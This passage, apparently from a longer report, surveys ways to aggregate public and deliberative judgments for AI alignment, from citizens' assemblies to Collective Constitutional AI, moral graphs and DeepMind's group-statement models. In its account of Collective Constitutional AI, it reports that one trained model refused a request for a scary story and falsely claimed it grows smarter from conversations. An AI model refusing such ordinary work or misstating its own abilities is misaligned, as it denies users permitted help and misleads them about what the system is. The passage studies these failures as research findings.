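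Amnesty International objected in *Organisation concerned at gaps in tomorrow’s draft ballot paper options* that suggestions of legal uncertainty had come too late for proper debate. Some members were confused about what they had voted for. Another member was angry at the suggestion that anyone had misled them, and Laffoy saw no basis for repeating the ballot. Either way, the 50 to 39 vote is a poor measure of how many members wanted abortion to stay in the constitution. A developer who wants to know people's goals should ask about them separately from the means.

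Members also wrote comments on wider policy, which Laffoy's report printed in full, and the assembly drew five further recommendations from them. According to TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment* (2017), a point counted as a consensus if about 25% of members raised it. This makes some sense because someone who doesn't mention a point in a free-form comment may still agree with it, but it is a much weaker standard than the word "consensus" suggests. The comments also mostly concerned matters outside the ballots, so we can't learn from them why 79 people voted against keeping the article.

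### France's convention on the end of life

France ran a similar exercise from December 2022 to April 2023 and recorded more of the members' arguments. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, brought together 184 randomly chosen people for 27 days. The prime minister had asked them whether the existing rules on end-of-life care suited the situations patients face. A 2016 law let doctors keep some dying patients deeply sedated until death, but it did not allow assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, or euthanasia, in which someone else gives it.

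CESE's *Rapport de la Convention Citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) states that 97% of the convention's members thought existing arrangements for end-of-life care needed improvement. The convention adopted 65 proposals on subjects such as home care, staff training and equal access to palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure the illness. The most popular proposals had 82% to 94% support.

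Seventy-six percent favored allowing assisted dying and 23% opposed it. Supporters wanted to respect patients' freedom to choose, help people for whom sedation was not enough, and end the ambiguity of current practice. Opponents argued that few people knew about the 2016 law and doctors seldom applied it, so the country should first use it fully. They also feared abuse of people with disabilities and others who might be vulnerable, and worried that the change would unsettle a health system in which many professionals objected to it.

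Both sides could therefore support better palliative care, but for different reasons. Opponents of assisted dying could see it as the alternative, while supporters could see it as necessary but insufficient, because some patients would still suffer. The convention presented its proposals on care as a foundation to put in place whether or not the law on assisted dying changed. This was sensible because it let the country act on what members agreed on without first settling their disagreement about assisted dying.

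The 76% majority was less united on what form assisted dying should take. CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) reports that 39.9% wanted to let patients choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia, while 28.2% wanted assisted suicide to be the rule and euthanasia an exception. Another 10% supported assisted suicide alone and 3% euthanasia alone. No form had a majority, much as no opinion has a majority in a plurality decision.

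The test of the narrowest grounds works better here than it did for many American courts. Everyone who wanted patients to have a free choice would presumably also allow euthanasia in exceptional cases, such as when a patient is physically unable to take a drug. The free-choice position (39.9% support) therefore permits almost everything permitted by the position that allows euthanasia only as an exception (28.2%), and 68% of members would accept what the narrower position permits. They would still disagree about how much further the law should go. Some members who preferred the exception wanted to limit how far medical staff had to take part, and a law offering free choice would not meet that concern.

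Members who thought alike formed opinion groups halfway through the convention. The report describes eight positions, from applying the existing law to giving access without requiring a medical condition, and sets out arguments for them. Members voted on nineteen detailed approaches. Anyone drafting a law can see from this record which safeguards mattered to which group and why. Each group chose which arguments to publish, and individual members may have had other reasons. But a later decision-maker can learn much more from these arguments than from Ireland's totals, especially on issues that still divided members, such as access for minors.

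### Agreement on what matters

In 2006, the political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed that a divided group should aim for meta-consensus, in which members agree on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate, even if they rank them differently. People can accept that an opponent's values deserve weight, that a disputed factual belief is credible, or that a list contains the right options to choose from. The French convention came close to the last of these. Its members never agreed on the best form of assisted dying, but they produced a common list of approaches and arguments.

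Northern Ireland is a harder example. Unionists want it to remain part of the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland. A unionist can accept that a nationalist's Irish identity rests on history and experience that deserve respect, without sharing that identity or wanting a united Ireland. The two would still vote differently, but each would think a settlement had to take account of both identities.

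Groups can reach meta-consensus without agreeing on a verdict, which a shared-verdict target needs. In the case of the reference letter that says nothing about a theft, the groups might all accept that it matters whether the letter misleads its reader, whether the employer could suffer a loss and whether the applicant deserves another chance. They could still disagree about writing it, so their meta-consensus would not give the reward model a score. But the developer could use it to decide which facts to vary when collecting further judgments.

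### The Deliberative Reason Index

Ballots alone can't show whether people's reasons and choices move together. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measured this with a Deliberative Reason Index. They calculated it before and after deliberation, as follows:

1. Each member privately sorts about 20 to 40 statements on the issue, from the one they agree with most to the one they agree with least. These statements are called considerations, and they include both values and factual beliefs.
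2. Each member ranks a short list of policy options, usually fewer than ten.
3. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate the correlation x between the two people's considerations. A value of 1 means they sorted the statements identically, 0 means their sortings are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.
4. The researchers calculate the correlation y between the same two people's rankings of the options.
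5. They plot the pair as a point (x, y) and measure its distance from the line on which x and y are equal. This distance is |x − y| / √2.
6. They average the distances for each member's pairs, convert the averages into scores that are higher when the distances are smaller, and combine the members' scores into one for the group.

A group of twelve has 66 pairs. A group score near zero is roughly what random answers would give. Here are four constructed pairs:

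| Pair | Agreement on considerations (x) | Agreement on preferences (y) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons, similar choices | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Opposed reasons, opposed choices | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Different reasons, similar choices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Similar reasons, different choices | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

The index rates two people as perfectly consistent if they disagree about everything, but as inconsistent if they agree on what to do for different reasons, which Sunstein regards as a useful kind of agreement. If the third pair discovered by talking that they also disagreed about the choice, their agreement on it (y) might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The index would then rise, but a developer looking for shared verdicts would have one fewer.

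Niemeyer and his colleagues want disagreements over what to do to be in proportion to disagreements over the considerations, so that members can understand why they differ. They do not treat consensus as the goal. In this case, agreement on the outcome is enough, since all three groups refuse the false reference whatever the index would be. The index matters more when a developer has to predict verdicts on new cases. If people with similar considerations reliably make similar choices, a change in the facts that bear on those considerations should have a predictable effect on their choices. Where reasons and choices are only loosely connected, agreement on current cases is weak evidence that people will agree on new ones.

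### Results from 19 forums

The biggest change was in a citizens' jury of twelve people in Far North Queensland, Australia. Their options for a rough road through the Daintree rainforest ranged from paving it to closing it and restoring the land. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. At the start, the jurors agreed a good deal about the considerations but disagreed about the options, a mismatch that Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. By the end, the jurors' preferences matched the agreement that already existed in their considerations.

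This was the fourth kind of inconsistency in the table, in which people have similar reasons but make different choices. Niemeyer and colleagues found the same starting pattern in many of their forums, so their results are mainly evidence that discussion helps people act on reasons they already share. They provide much less evidence about how discussion affects people who agree on an outcome for different reasons, which is what a developer of a shared-verdict target would most like to know.

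The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums and fell in three. Eleven of the increases were statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for increases. Taking part raised a member's score by about 0.12 on average, after adjustment for age, sex, education and the design of the forum. In one forum, which had 152 members and almost no introductory activities, the score fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

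Answering the same survey twice might itself raise the score, but comparison groups in two of the studies help rule this out. In Uppsala, Sweden, the score rose by 0.19 and 0.24 in two deliberating groups and fell by 0.12 among people who only took the surveys. In an Australian jury on genome editing, the score rose by 0.13, compared with 0.02 in the comparison group.

The design of the forum mattered most. Niemeyer and colleagues rated each forum from 1 to 5 on group building, meaning opening activities that prepare members to work together. At level 3, organizers brief members on the norms of good discussion, and at level 4, members write their own rules. Each additional level was associated with a score about 0.08 higher, and group building seemed to help most on complicated topics. The prospect of influencing policy did not reliably help, and on complicated topics it was associated with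 lower scores, perhaps because members began to act strategically.

These findings come from small groups, all in Western countries. Only 387 of the 722 participants gave usable answers to both surveys, with 7 to 52 per forum. The forums did not include the Irish or French assemblies, so the best-known assemblies have detailed voting records but no comparable measurements of how members' reasons relate to their choices.

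The score can also rise for a bad reason. In a forum on climate change, the most skeptical members acted strategically while decision-makers were in the room, then left when they realized that their views would not prevail. The score improved after they left. Niemeyer and colleagues treat this as an effect of strategic behavior, but developers should take it as a warning that losing dissenters can make a group appear to reason better. Anyone who uses such a measure should report who left.

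The index also works poorly with pairwise comparisons. If the only options are to write the false reference or refuse, two people's rankings are either identical (y = 1) or opposite (y = −1). Any two people who refuse then count as inconsistent unless they also sort every consideration in the same order. To use the index, a developer would have to offer several responses, such as refusing outright, offering a truthful letter, and writing the false reference with a warning, and ask people to rank them.

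### From a few policy votes to many small judgments

In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questionnaire before and after reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. Unlike an assembly's members, they don't have to write a recommendation together. Most participants in the 2023 poll accepted chatbots that seem human, as long as users know they are dealing with a chatbot.

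Some people may hold that view because they object to deception, and others because they worry that lonely users will become dependent on a machine. Both groups would want a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but they might disagree about one that discloses this clearly and then encourages a user to talk to it for six hours a day. The organizers could not detect this difference from the average change in support for a policy. They would need to match each person's considerations with that person's choices, as Niemeyer and colleagues did, and include questions on cases where the reasons lead to different answers.

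An assembly's results also depend on who runs it and who agrees to attend. The risks Carolan lists include groupthink and the influence of organizers and experts over how members see the issue. In Ireland, the lawyers' description of one risk may have changed the result of the second ballot. People chosen by lot can decline the invitation, and in the Uppsala study the low chance of influencing policy discouraged some of the people who most wanted influence. A company that convened an assembly on its own product would have at least as much power over the framing as a government does, and would probably face less outside scrutiny.

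Assemblies are also too slow to judge a large dataset. The Irish assembly spent about 80 hours in session and recorded votes on 17 questions, or nearly five hours per question. At that rate, an assembly meeting around the clock would need about 125 years to get through the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset. Software that helps groups draft common statements, which researchers have tried in a virtual assembly, could reduce the time, but nobody could deliberate at length about every pair of answers.

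A developer could instead reserve assemblies for a few contested cases and leave ordinary comparisons to annotators. The letter that omits the theft would suit an assembly, because the groups' reasons for refusing the false reference don't settle it. Members could vote on versions of the letter in which the theft happened ten years ago or last month, and the new job is in a warehouse or a bank. If the developer kept each member's votes and reasons together, it could see which facts changed each member's vote, which can't be learned from Ireland's published totals.

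## Experiments in which the public drafts rules for AI

An online vote can cover many more questions than an assembly that spends hours on each one, but voters give each question much less thought. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, held an online vote on how a chatbot should behave and then trained a language model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as possibly one of the first times that members of the public collectively directed a language model's behavior through an online process.

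The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements, so a typical participant voted on about one in seven.

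Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part, because pilots without this filter attracted too much spam. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But people can easily hear of a product without reading about it or discussing it, so the sample probably left out many people with little interest in AI.

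### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis places each participant on a two-dimensional map based on their votes, then looks for clusters, which it treats as opinion groups. Here it found two, which Huang and colleagues list as having 708 and 386 members. These figures add up to 92 more people than the study's stated total, but one group was apparently nearly twice as large as the other.

The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus. Let P(agree | g, s) be the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree" on statement s. With k groups, the score is

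GAC(s) = P(agree | g₁, s) × P(agree | g₂, s) × … × P(agree | gₖ, s).

Only "agree" votes count toward the score, so a "pass" lowers it as much as a "disagree" does. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. Two groups with equal support reach that when about 85% of each agrees (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). A statement with 99% support in one group and 74% in the other also passes, while one with 84% in both fails. A statement always fails if any group's support is below 72.3%, because the other groups' probabilities can't exceed 1.

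Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers worked down the ranked list of public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This made the two constitutions easier to compare, but it meant that the public support a rule needed depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution rather than on any view about how much agreement is enough.

The same cutoff would also be much stricter if Polis had found more groups:

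| Number of groups | Score if 85% of every group agrees | Support needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 97% |

A developer could correct for this by taking the kth root of the product, which stays at 0.85 however many groups there are. But taking the root weakens the protection for minorities. If nineteen groups support a statement at 95% and a twentieth supports it at 20%, the corrected score is 0.88, which passes a cutoff of 0.85. The simplest shared-verdict target avoids both problems by using the support of the least approving group.

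Under both methods, a small group can still block a statement. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and Polis sorts them into groups of 500, 480 and 20. A statement has 95% support in the two large groups and 50% in the small one. It scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.45 and fails, so the ten people in the small group who don't support it have blocked a statement that 94% of all voters agree with. If Polis had instead put the group of 20 together with the 480, the same votes would have given the combined group 93% support, and the statement would have passed with a score of 0.89.

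Letting an algorithm find the groups stops a developer from choosing groups that suit it. But the algorithm groups people who vote alike, so it can miss the differences in reasoning that matter for a shared-verdict target. In the false reference case, all three groups would agree that an assistant should not write the letter. Polis would treat them as one group unless their reasons led them to vote differently on other statements. Group-aware consensus therefore measures agreement between people who usually vote differently, not necessarily between people who reason differently.

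The scores are also imprecise. If the votes were spread evenly across the 275 statements, each received about 139, including perhaps 50 from the smaller group. With 50 votes, a measured support of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Many statements near the cutoff could have landed on the other side by chance.

### From votes to a trained model

The researchers merged similar public statements so that an idea wouldn't gain extra weight because many people had suggested it. They then turned each statement into an instruction for choosing between two answers, as Constitutional AI requires. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

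Some of these translations changed a prohibition into a comparison. Participants had voted that the AI "should not encourage" users to harm themselves or others, but under the principle, the better response is the one that "least encourages" it. If both responses encourage harm, one still counts as better. Over many comparisons, this should push a model away from encouraging harm, although participants had voted to prohibit it.

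The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models had the same original training data, human feedback on helpfulness, settings and random seeds, so any difference between them should come from the constitutions.

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. Some of this overlap came from the researchers, who had based seven of their 21 starting statements on Anthropic's constitution. At least five of those seven appeared in the public constitution in nearly the same words. The public version had more principles about objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behavior to encourage more often than bad behavior to avoid.

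The public's constitution had no direct counterpart to four of Anthropic's principles about avoiding harm or offense to people from non-Western or less industrialized societies, although one of the starting statements was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. All the voters were US adults, so most of the people these four principles were meant to protect were outside the groups whose agreement counted, even though many of them might use the same model.

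### How the two models behaved

The models had almost the same abilities. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, and the other scored 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%, respectively. Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution led by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This lead is barely statistically significant.

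The clearest benefit was on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it doesn't have enough information to answer a question about people. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain this. The emphasis on impartiality is another possible explanation, because the correct response to these questions is that there isn't enough information, and a model that has learned not to take sides may be more likely to give it. With only one trained model per constitution, the experiment can't show which principles made the difference.

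On a set of political opinion questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans at every position from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often. Refusing to give an opinion may be acceptable to every political group, but it leaves all of them without an answer. The public model was more direct on controversies that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows that it wasn't, while the other model replied that it had no view.

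Other examples suggest that the models had learned some of their principles too literally. One public principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. People who voted for that principle probably didn't want the model to refuse requests for scary stories. Another principle favored responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether the model could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter as it saw more data. The other model more accurately explained that conversations did not change what it knew. The public constitution also contained several principles about honesty, but the model had no instruction to prioritize them here.

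The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how common such mistakes were. Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. Nobody asked the 1,002 participants what they thought of the resulting answers, so the study shows that a public vote can change a model's behavior but not that the voters would approve of the change.

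### What the vote left out

The public constitution is mostly an agreement on abstractions, like the constitutions that Sunstein discusses. Its appendix lists statements that lacked enough agreement to be included. Some had little support overall, such as "AI should have emotion", "AI should be an ordained minister" and one against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others failed because the two groups disagreed, including two that the researchers had written. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and the other put individual liberty and personal responsibility ahead of collective welfare.

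The final constitution tells the model to choose the response that "most encourages the common good" and also the one that "most respects human autonomy". These instructions can conflict. Both values had enough support in each group, but neither view about which should come first did, so the constitution doesn't rank them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that real decisions about them need much more human input.

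The public principles would probably rule out the false reference letter, since they favor honest responses that nobody can use for scams. The principles on helping the user and not judging people favor writing the letter that leaves out a theft, but the principle on presenting all sides of a situation counts against it. The voters approved all these principles without saying which should take priority.

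The votes also came without reasons, so the Polis data could not reveal spurious unanimity. For example, nearly everyone might agree that the AI should be unbiased, some because they think chatbots lean left and others because they think chatbots lean right. If a developer then moved the model's answers left or right, one of these groups would think it had become more biased.

One response is to keep disagreements in the document. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) use Denmark as an example of a country that might write a constitution for its own AI model. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious objections. A contested provision has a main version, at least one minority version, and a record of who supports each and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open until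 someone knows where and how the model will operate, as when the laws of two countries conflict.

A disagreement would count as contested only if it lasted after informed discussion, came from an identifiable group and concerned values rather than facts that evidence could settle. These tests would separate many cases that a Polis vote mixes together. The two statements about liberty and the common good would probably qualify, but a dispute about whether chatbots lean left might not, because researchers can measure at least part of it. One committee would write both the majority and minority versions, because a separate committee might write the minority's version badly.

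Beltoft and colleagues have tested this only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee were developers, whom the simulation assumed to be honest. When dishonest citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, the process remained reliable until more than 55% of citizens were dishonest. But this result depends heavily on the honest developers. With at least 75% of citizens dishonest, the median share of harmless provisions was 58% when developers held half the seats and zero when they held a quarter or none. The simulation therefore shows that trusted committee members can protect the process if they are trustworthy, but a public that distrusts AI companies would question whether they are. Each simulated provision was also factually either harmful or harmless, so we can learn little from the results about provisions on which people disagree because of their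 values.

A contested provision would not give a reward model a score either. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the assistant could describe the range of views, use the majority version as a default that can be changed for particular deployments, or hand the decision to a person. All three could work for political questions. For the letter that omits the theft, a developer would still have to decide what the assistant does when no person is available.

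### Ranking the values behind a verdict

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject training on whatever people already agree about. They work at the Meaning Alignment Institute and received support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, which chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's event announcement *Collective Alignment*. They mainly object that the principles in Collective Constitutional AI are too vague to guide a model. One principle was to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which every group can support because it excludes almost nothing. Some of their other examples are less fair. They list "The AI should not give advice" among the shared values that the process identified, but Huang and colleagues had excluded that statement for lack of support.

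They also object to favoring items with support from many different groups, which they think means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". People learn about values over time, and those who have faced a particular situation may understand it better than everyone else. On this view, a method that looks for common ground would miss what those people have learned.

Their alternative is a moral graph, a network of values in which each link records that people consider one value wiser than another in a certain context. They built one with 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation:

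1. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do homework. The third asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the AI should consider in its answer. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, it asked about their own experiences and what they had paid attention to when making similar choices.
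3. The chatbot summarized the answers on a "values card", which lists things to pay attention to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, listed signs of genuine interest and opportunities to guide someone toward their passions.
4. GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added a link.
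5. PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages, then picked the winning values. A value scores highly if people consider it wiser than other values that themselves score highly.

In the fourth step, a value counts as "wiser" than another if it clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else that matters. Participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" for motivating a child, because both are meant to foster a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed a better way to do that. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since these are separate goods.

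The final graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle in which the judgments contradicted one another. A typical participant needed 15 minutes. Afterward, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. The researchers also showed each participant their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly. For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis votes with 300 people each. The moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant.

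The researchers also found some support for their claim about experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having or considering an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose toward the top of the PageRank results as the graph grew, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is one value on one question, so it shows that the method can pick out relevant experience, but not how reliably.

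The moral graph collects the reasons behind people's verdicts and sets the verdicts aside, which is the opposite of training on shared verdicts. A transcript in the appendix shows how this can go wrong. A participant began by saying that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. After several questions, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which the AI should help users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant replied that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own, and accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The card left out the participant's clear verdict on the abortion. Some of the graph's agreement may exist because the interviews removed what people disagreed about.

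The stories are another weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make a change of values look like an improvement, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A good test would be to write equally persuasive stories for the opposite change, such as from curiosity to discipline, and check whether people still prefer the same value. The appendix presents the 89% figure as the share of participants with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value over their own, but a person can think a result is fair without agreeing with it.

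Ranking reasons also gives up an advantage Sunstein sees in modest agreements. If a majority decided that concern for employers was a wiser reason to refuse the false reference than obedience to God, the religious group would get the verdict it wanted but also learn that others thought less of its reason. A developer has little to gain from ranking reasons when the groups agree on what to do. The ranking might be more useful for the second letter, where the reasons conflict and the developer needs some way to choose. But a link needs only a majority of all participants, so a small religious group could lose every comparison, and it would lack the protection that group-aware consensus gives.

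### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI has asked the public to judge particular answers. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants read prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the ideal response, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

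A reasoning model ranked the same four answers according to the Model Spec, which participants didn't read, and OpenAI compared its rankings with theirs. On average, the rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about what an AI model should be willing to say, especially on politics, on sexual or graphic content, and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

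The 80% figure partly reflects the reasoning model's earlier training. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even without the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would show how much of the agreement is due to the document. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show whether every group agreed. OpenAI looked for preferences shared across the whole crowd and left disagreements among participants for later research.

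OpenAI then used the rankings and explanations to draft changes to the Model Spec. In one version, a researcher proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. In the other, a model did both jobs. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. OpenAI adopted some changes but turned down or postponed others, including two that participants had favored: political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. It said participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. That concern is reasonable, but because OpenAI made the final decisions, the public's role was only advisory. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

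In a follow-up study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the reasons more directly. They published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 of the prompts. After ranking the answers, participants rated six suggested criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. A smaller "core" set has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

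One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. In the full set, the average ratings favored both "State a clear moral objection" and "Maintain a neutral, non-judgmental tone". The core set includes neither. Under it, the assistant should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. This is close to an incompletely theorized agreement, because the assistant can respond without first settling whether to condemn the manager.

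Hitzig and colleagues chose the core criteria by average rating, so one large group could have determined the choice. They warn that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants. The criteria that people wrote themselves are even weaker evidence of agreement, because only its writer rated each one.

The researchers then tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters. When one answer met the criteria better than another, an individual rater preferred it a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The criteria predicted the crowd's combined ranking better. The full set put 75% of pairs in the right order and the core set put 76%, so removing the conflicting criteria hardly affected accuracy. This is encouraging for training AI on shared verdicts, but two of the three answers to each prompt were rewrites of the third, which had been the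 crowd's favorite. The conflicting criteria might matter more when answers differ in their basic approach, such as when one scolds the manager and another doesn't.

### Agreement on rules and agreement on answers

People in these studies seem to agree more readily on rules than on answers, but the studies measured agreement in different ways. Huang and colleagues scored the divisiveness of each Polis statement as 1 minus the gap between the "agree" and "disagree" shares. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a split of about 88% to 12% if nobody passes. OpenAI's participants agreed with its ranker about 80% of the time, and individual choices in the CoVal test matched the criteria only a little over 60% of the time. OpenAI also deliberately chose prompts on which people might disagree, while Polis participants could vote on statements as uncontroversial as "The AI should be kind".

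Agreeing with a rule is also easier than ranking answers. A voter can support honesty, helpfulness and kindness without choosing between them, but someone ranking four answers may have to put a kind answer below an honest one. Part of the high agreement in Collective Constitutional AI therefore probably arose because participants never had to make such choices. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behavior, because people may support a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

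When the public judges answers instead of writing rules, someone still has to work out what the judgments imply for other prompts. In OpenAI's study, the company and its models inferred rules from the public's choices. When the public writes the rules, the model interprets them. Participants in the two studies had no chance to correct either interpretation.

A better experiment would ask the same people to vote on rules such as "The AI should not help to mislead people" and "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", then judge the false reference and the letter that omits the theft, and then say which rule mattered more in each case. If they agreed more on which requests the AI should refuse than on the rules, this would support Sunstein's view that people can often agree on cases when they can't agree on principles. If they agreed on the rules but split on the letter that omits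 the theft, the developer would know that the rules don't settle that case and that the model shouldn't be left to choose between them.

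## Controlled experiments with AI that writes group statements

When the public votes on rules for AI, people can choose only among statements already written. If none of these suits every group, no way of counting the votes will find one that does. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead had a language model read the opinions of a group's members and write a new statement for them to approve. Their two main studies, published in 2022 and 2024, both used Chinchilla, a 2022 model far weaker than those available in 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how well AI can write such statements now. What people were agreeing to when they approved a statement is a more lasting question.

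### Predicting approval person by person

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked 3,211 people in the United Kingdom about political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. The participants worked in 746 small groups, and the method had five steps:

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, with reasons.
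2. A language model read the question and the opinions, and drafted 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model read one member's opinion and one draft at a time, and predicted how strongly that member would agree with that draft.
4. A welfare function, which is a formula for combining several people's scores, turned the predictions into one group score per draft.
5. The members saw the draft with the highest group score. They rated how much they agreed with it and, separately, how good it was, each on a seven-point scale.

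The reward model learned much as an ordinary one does, from pairs of drafts that the same person had rated differently. But because it also takes a member's opinion as input, it can score the same draft high for one person and low for another. Each member counts as a group of one, so nobody has to decide which groups are relevant. Treating each person as a group is practical for five people, but much less so for everyone who uses a chatbot.

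A single number, α, sets how much the welfare function favors the least satisfied members. If uᵢ is member i's predicted agreement and there are n members, the group score for any α other than 1 is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the researchers use the nth root of the product of the scores, which ranks drafts by their product, as group-aware consensus does. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score, which is the simplest shared-verdict target. Here are two constructed drafts for a group of four:

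| Draft | Predicted agreement | Average (α = 0) | Root of product (α = 1) | Lowest score (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

X scores higher by the average, and Y scores higher by the other two formulas. But when Bakker and colleagues used each of the three formulas to pick drafts for real groups, they found no reliable difference in ratings from either the average member or the least satisfied one. They suggest that drafts chosen by the average already pleased dissenters more than usual, which left little for the other formulas to improve.

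The training data may also help explain the null result. The reward model learned only from which of two drafts the same person preferred, so the data didn't show whether a score of 3 meant the same for Ann as for Bob. Adding two points to all of Ann's scores would never change which draft has the highest average, but it could change who appears least satisfied, so a formula based on the lowest score might protect the wrong person. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of target doesn't matter.

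In about half the rounds, group members started on different sides of the question. In 41% of these divided rounds, the full system produced a draft that every member at least somewhat agreed with, compared with 32% without the reward model to choose among drafts. Predicting approval therefore helped, but in most divided rounds the system still didn't produce a draft that everyone agreed with, even though groups had no more than five members.

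Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the model was using the members' opinions or just writing things that most people like. They secretly left out one or two of the five opinions. Members whose opinions the model had received agreed with the resulting statement more than those whose opinions were left out, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, though both rated its quality similarly. The opinions therefore affected the content, but the difference was modest, and much of a statement's appeal evidently didn't depend on whether the model had received a particular person's opinion.

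### The Habermas Machine

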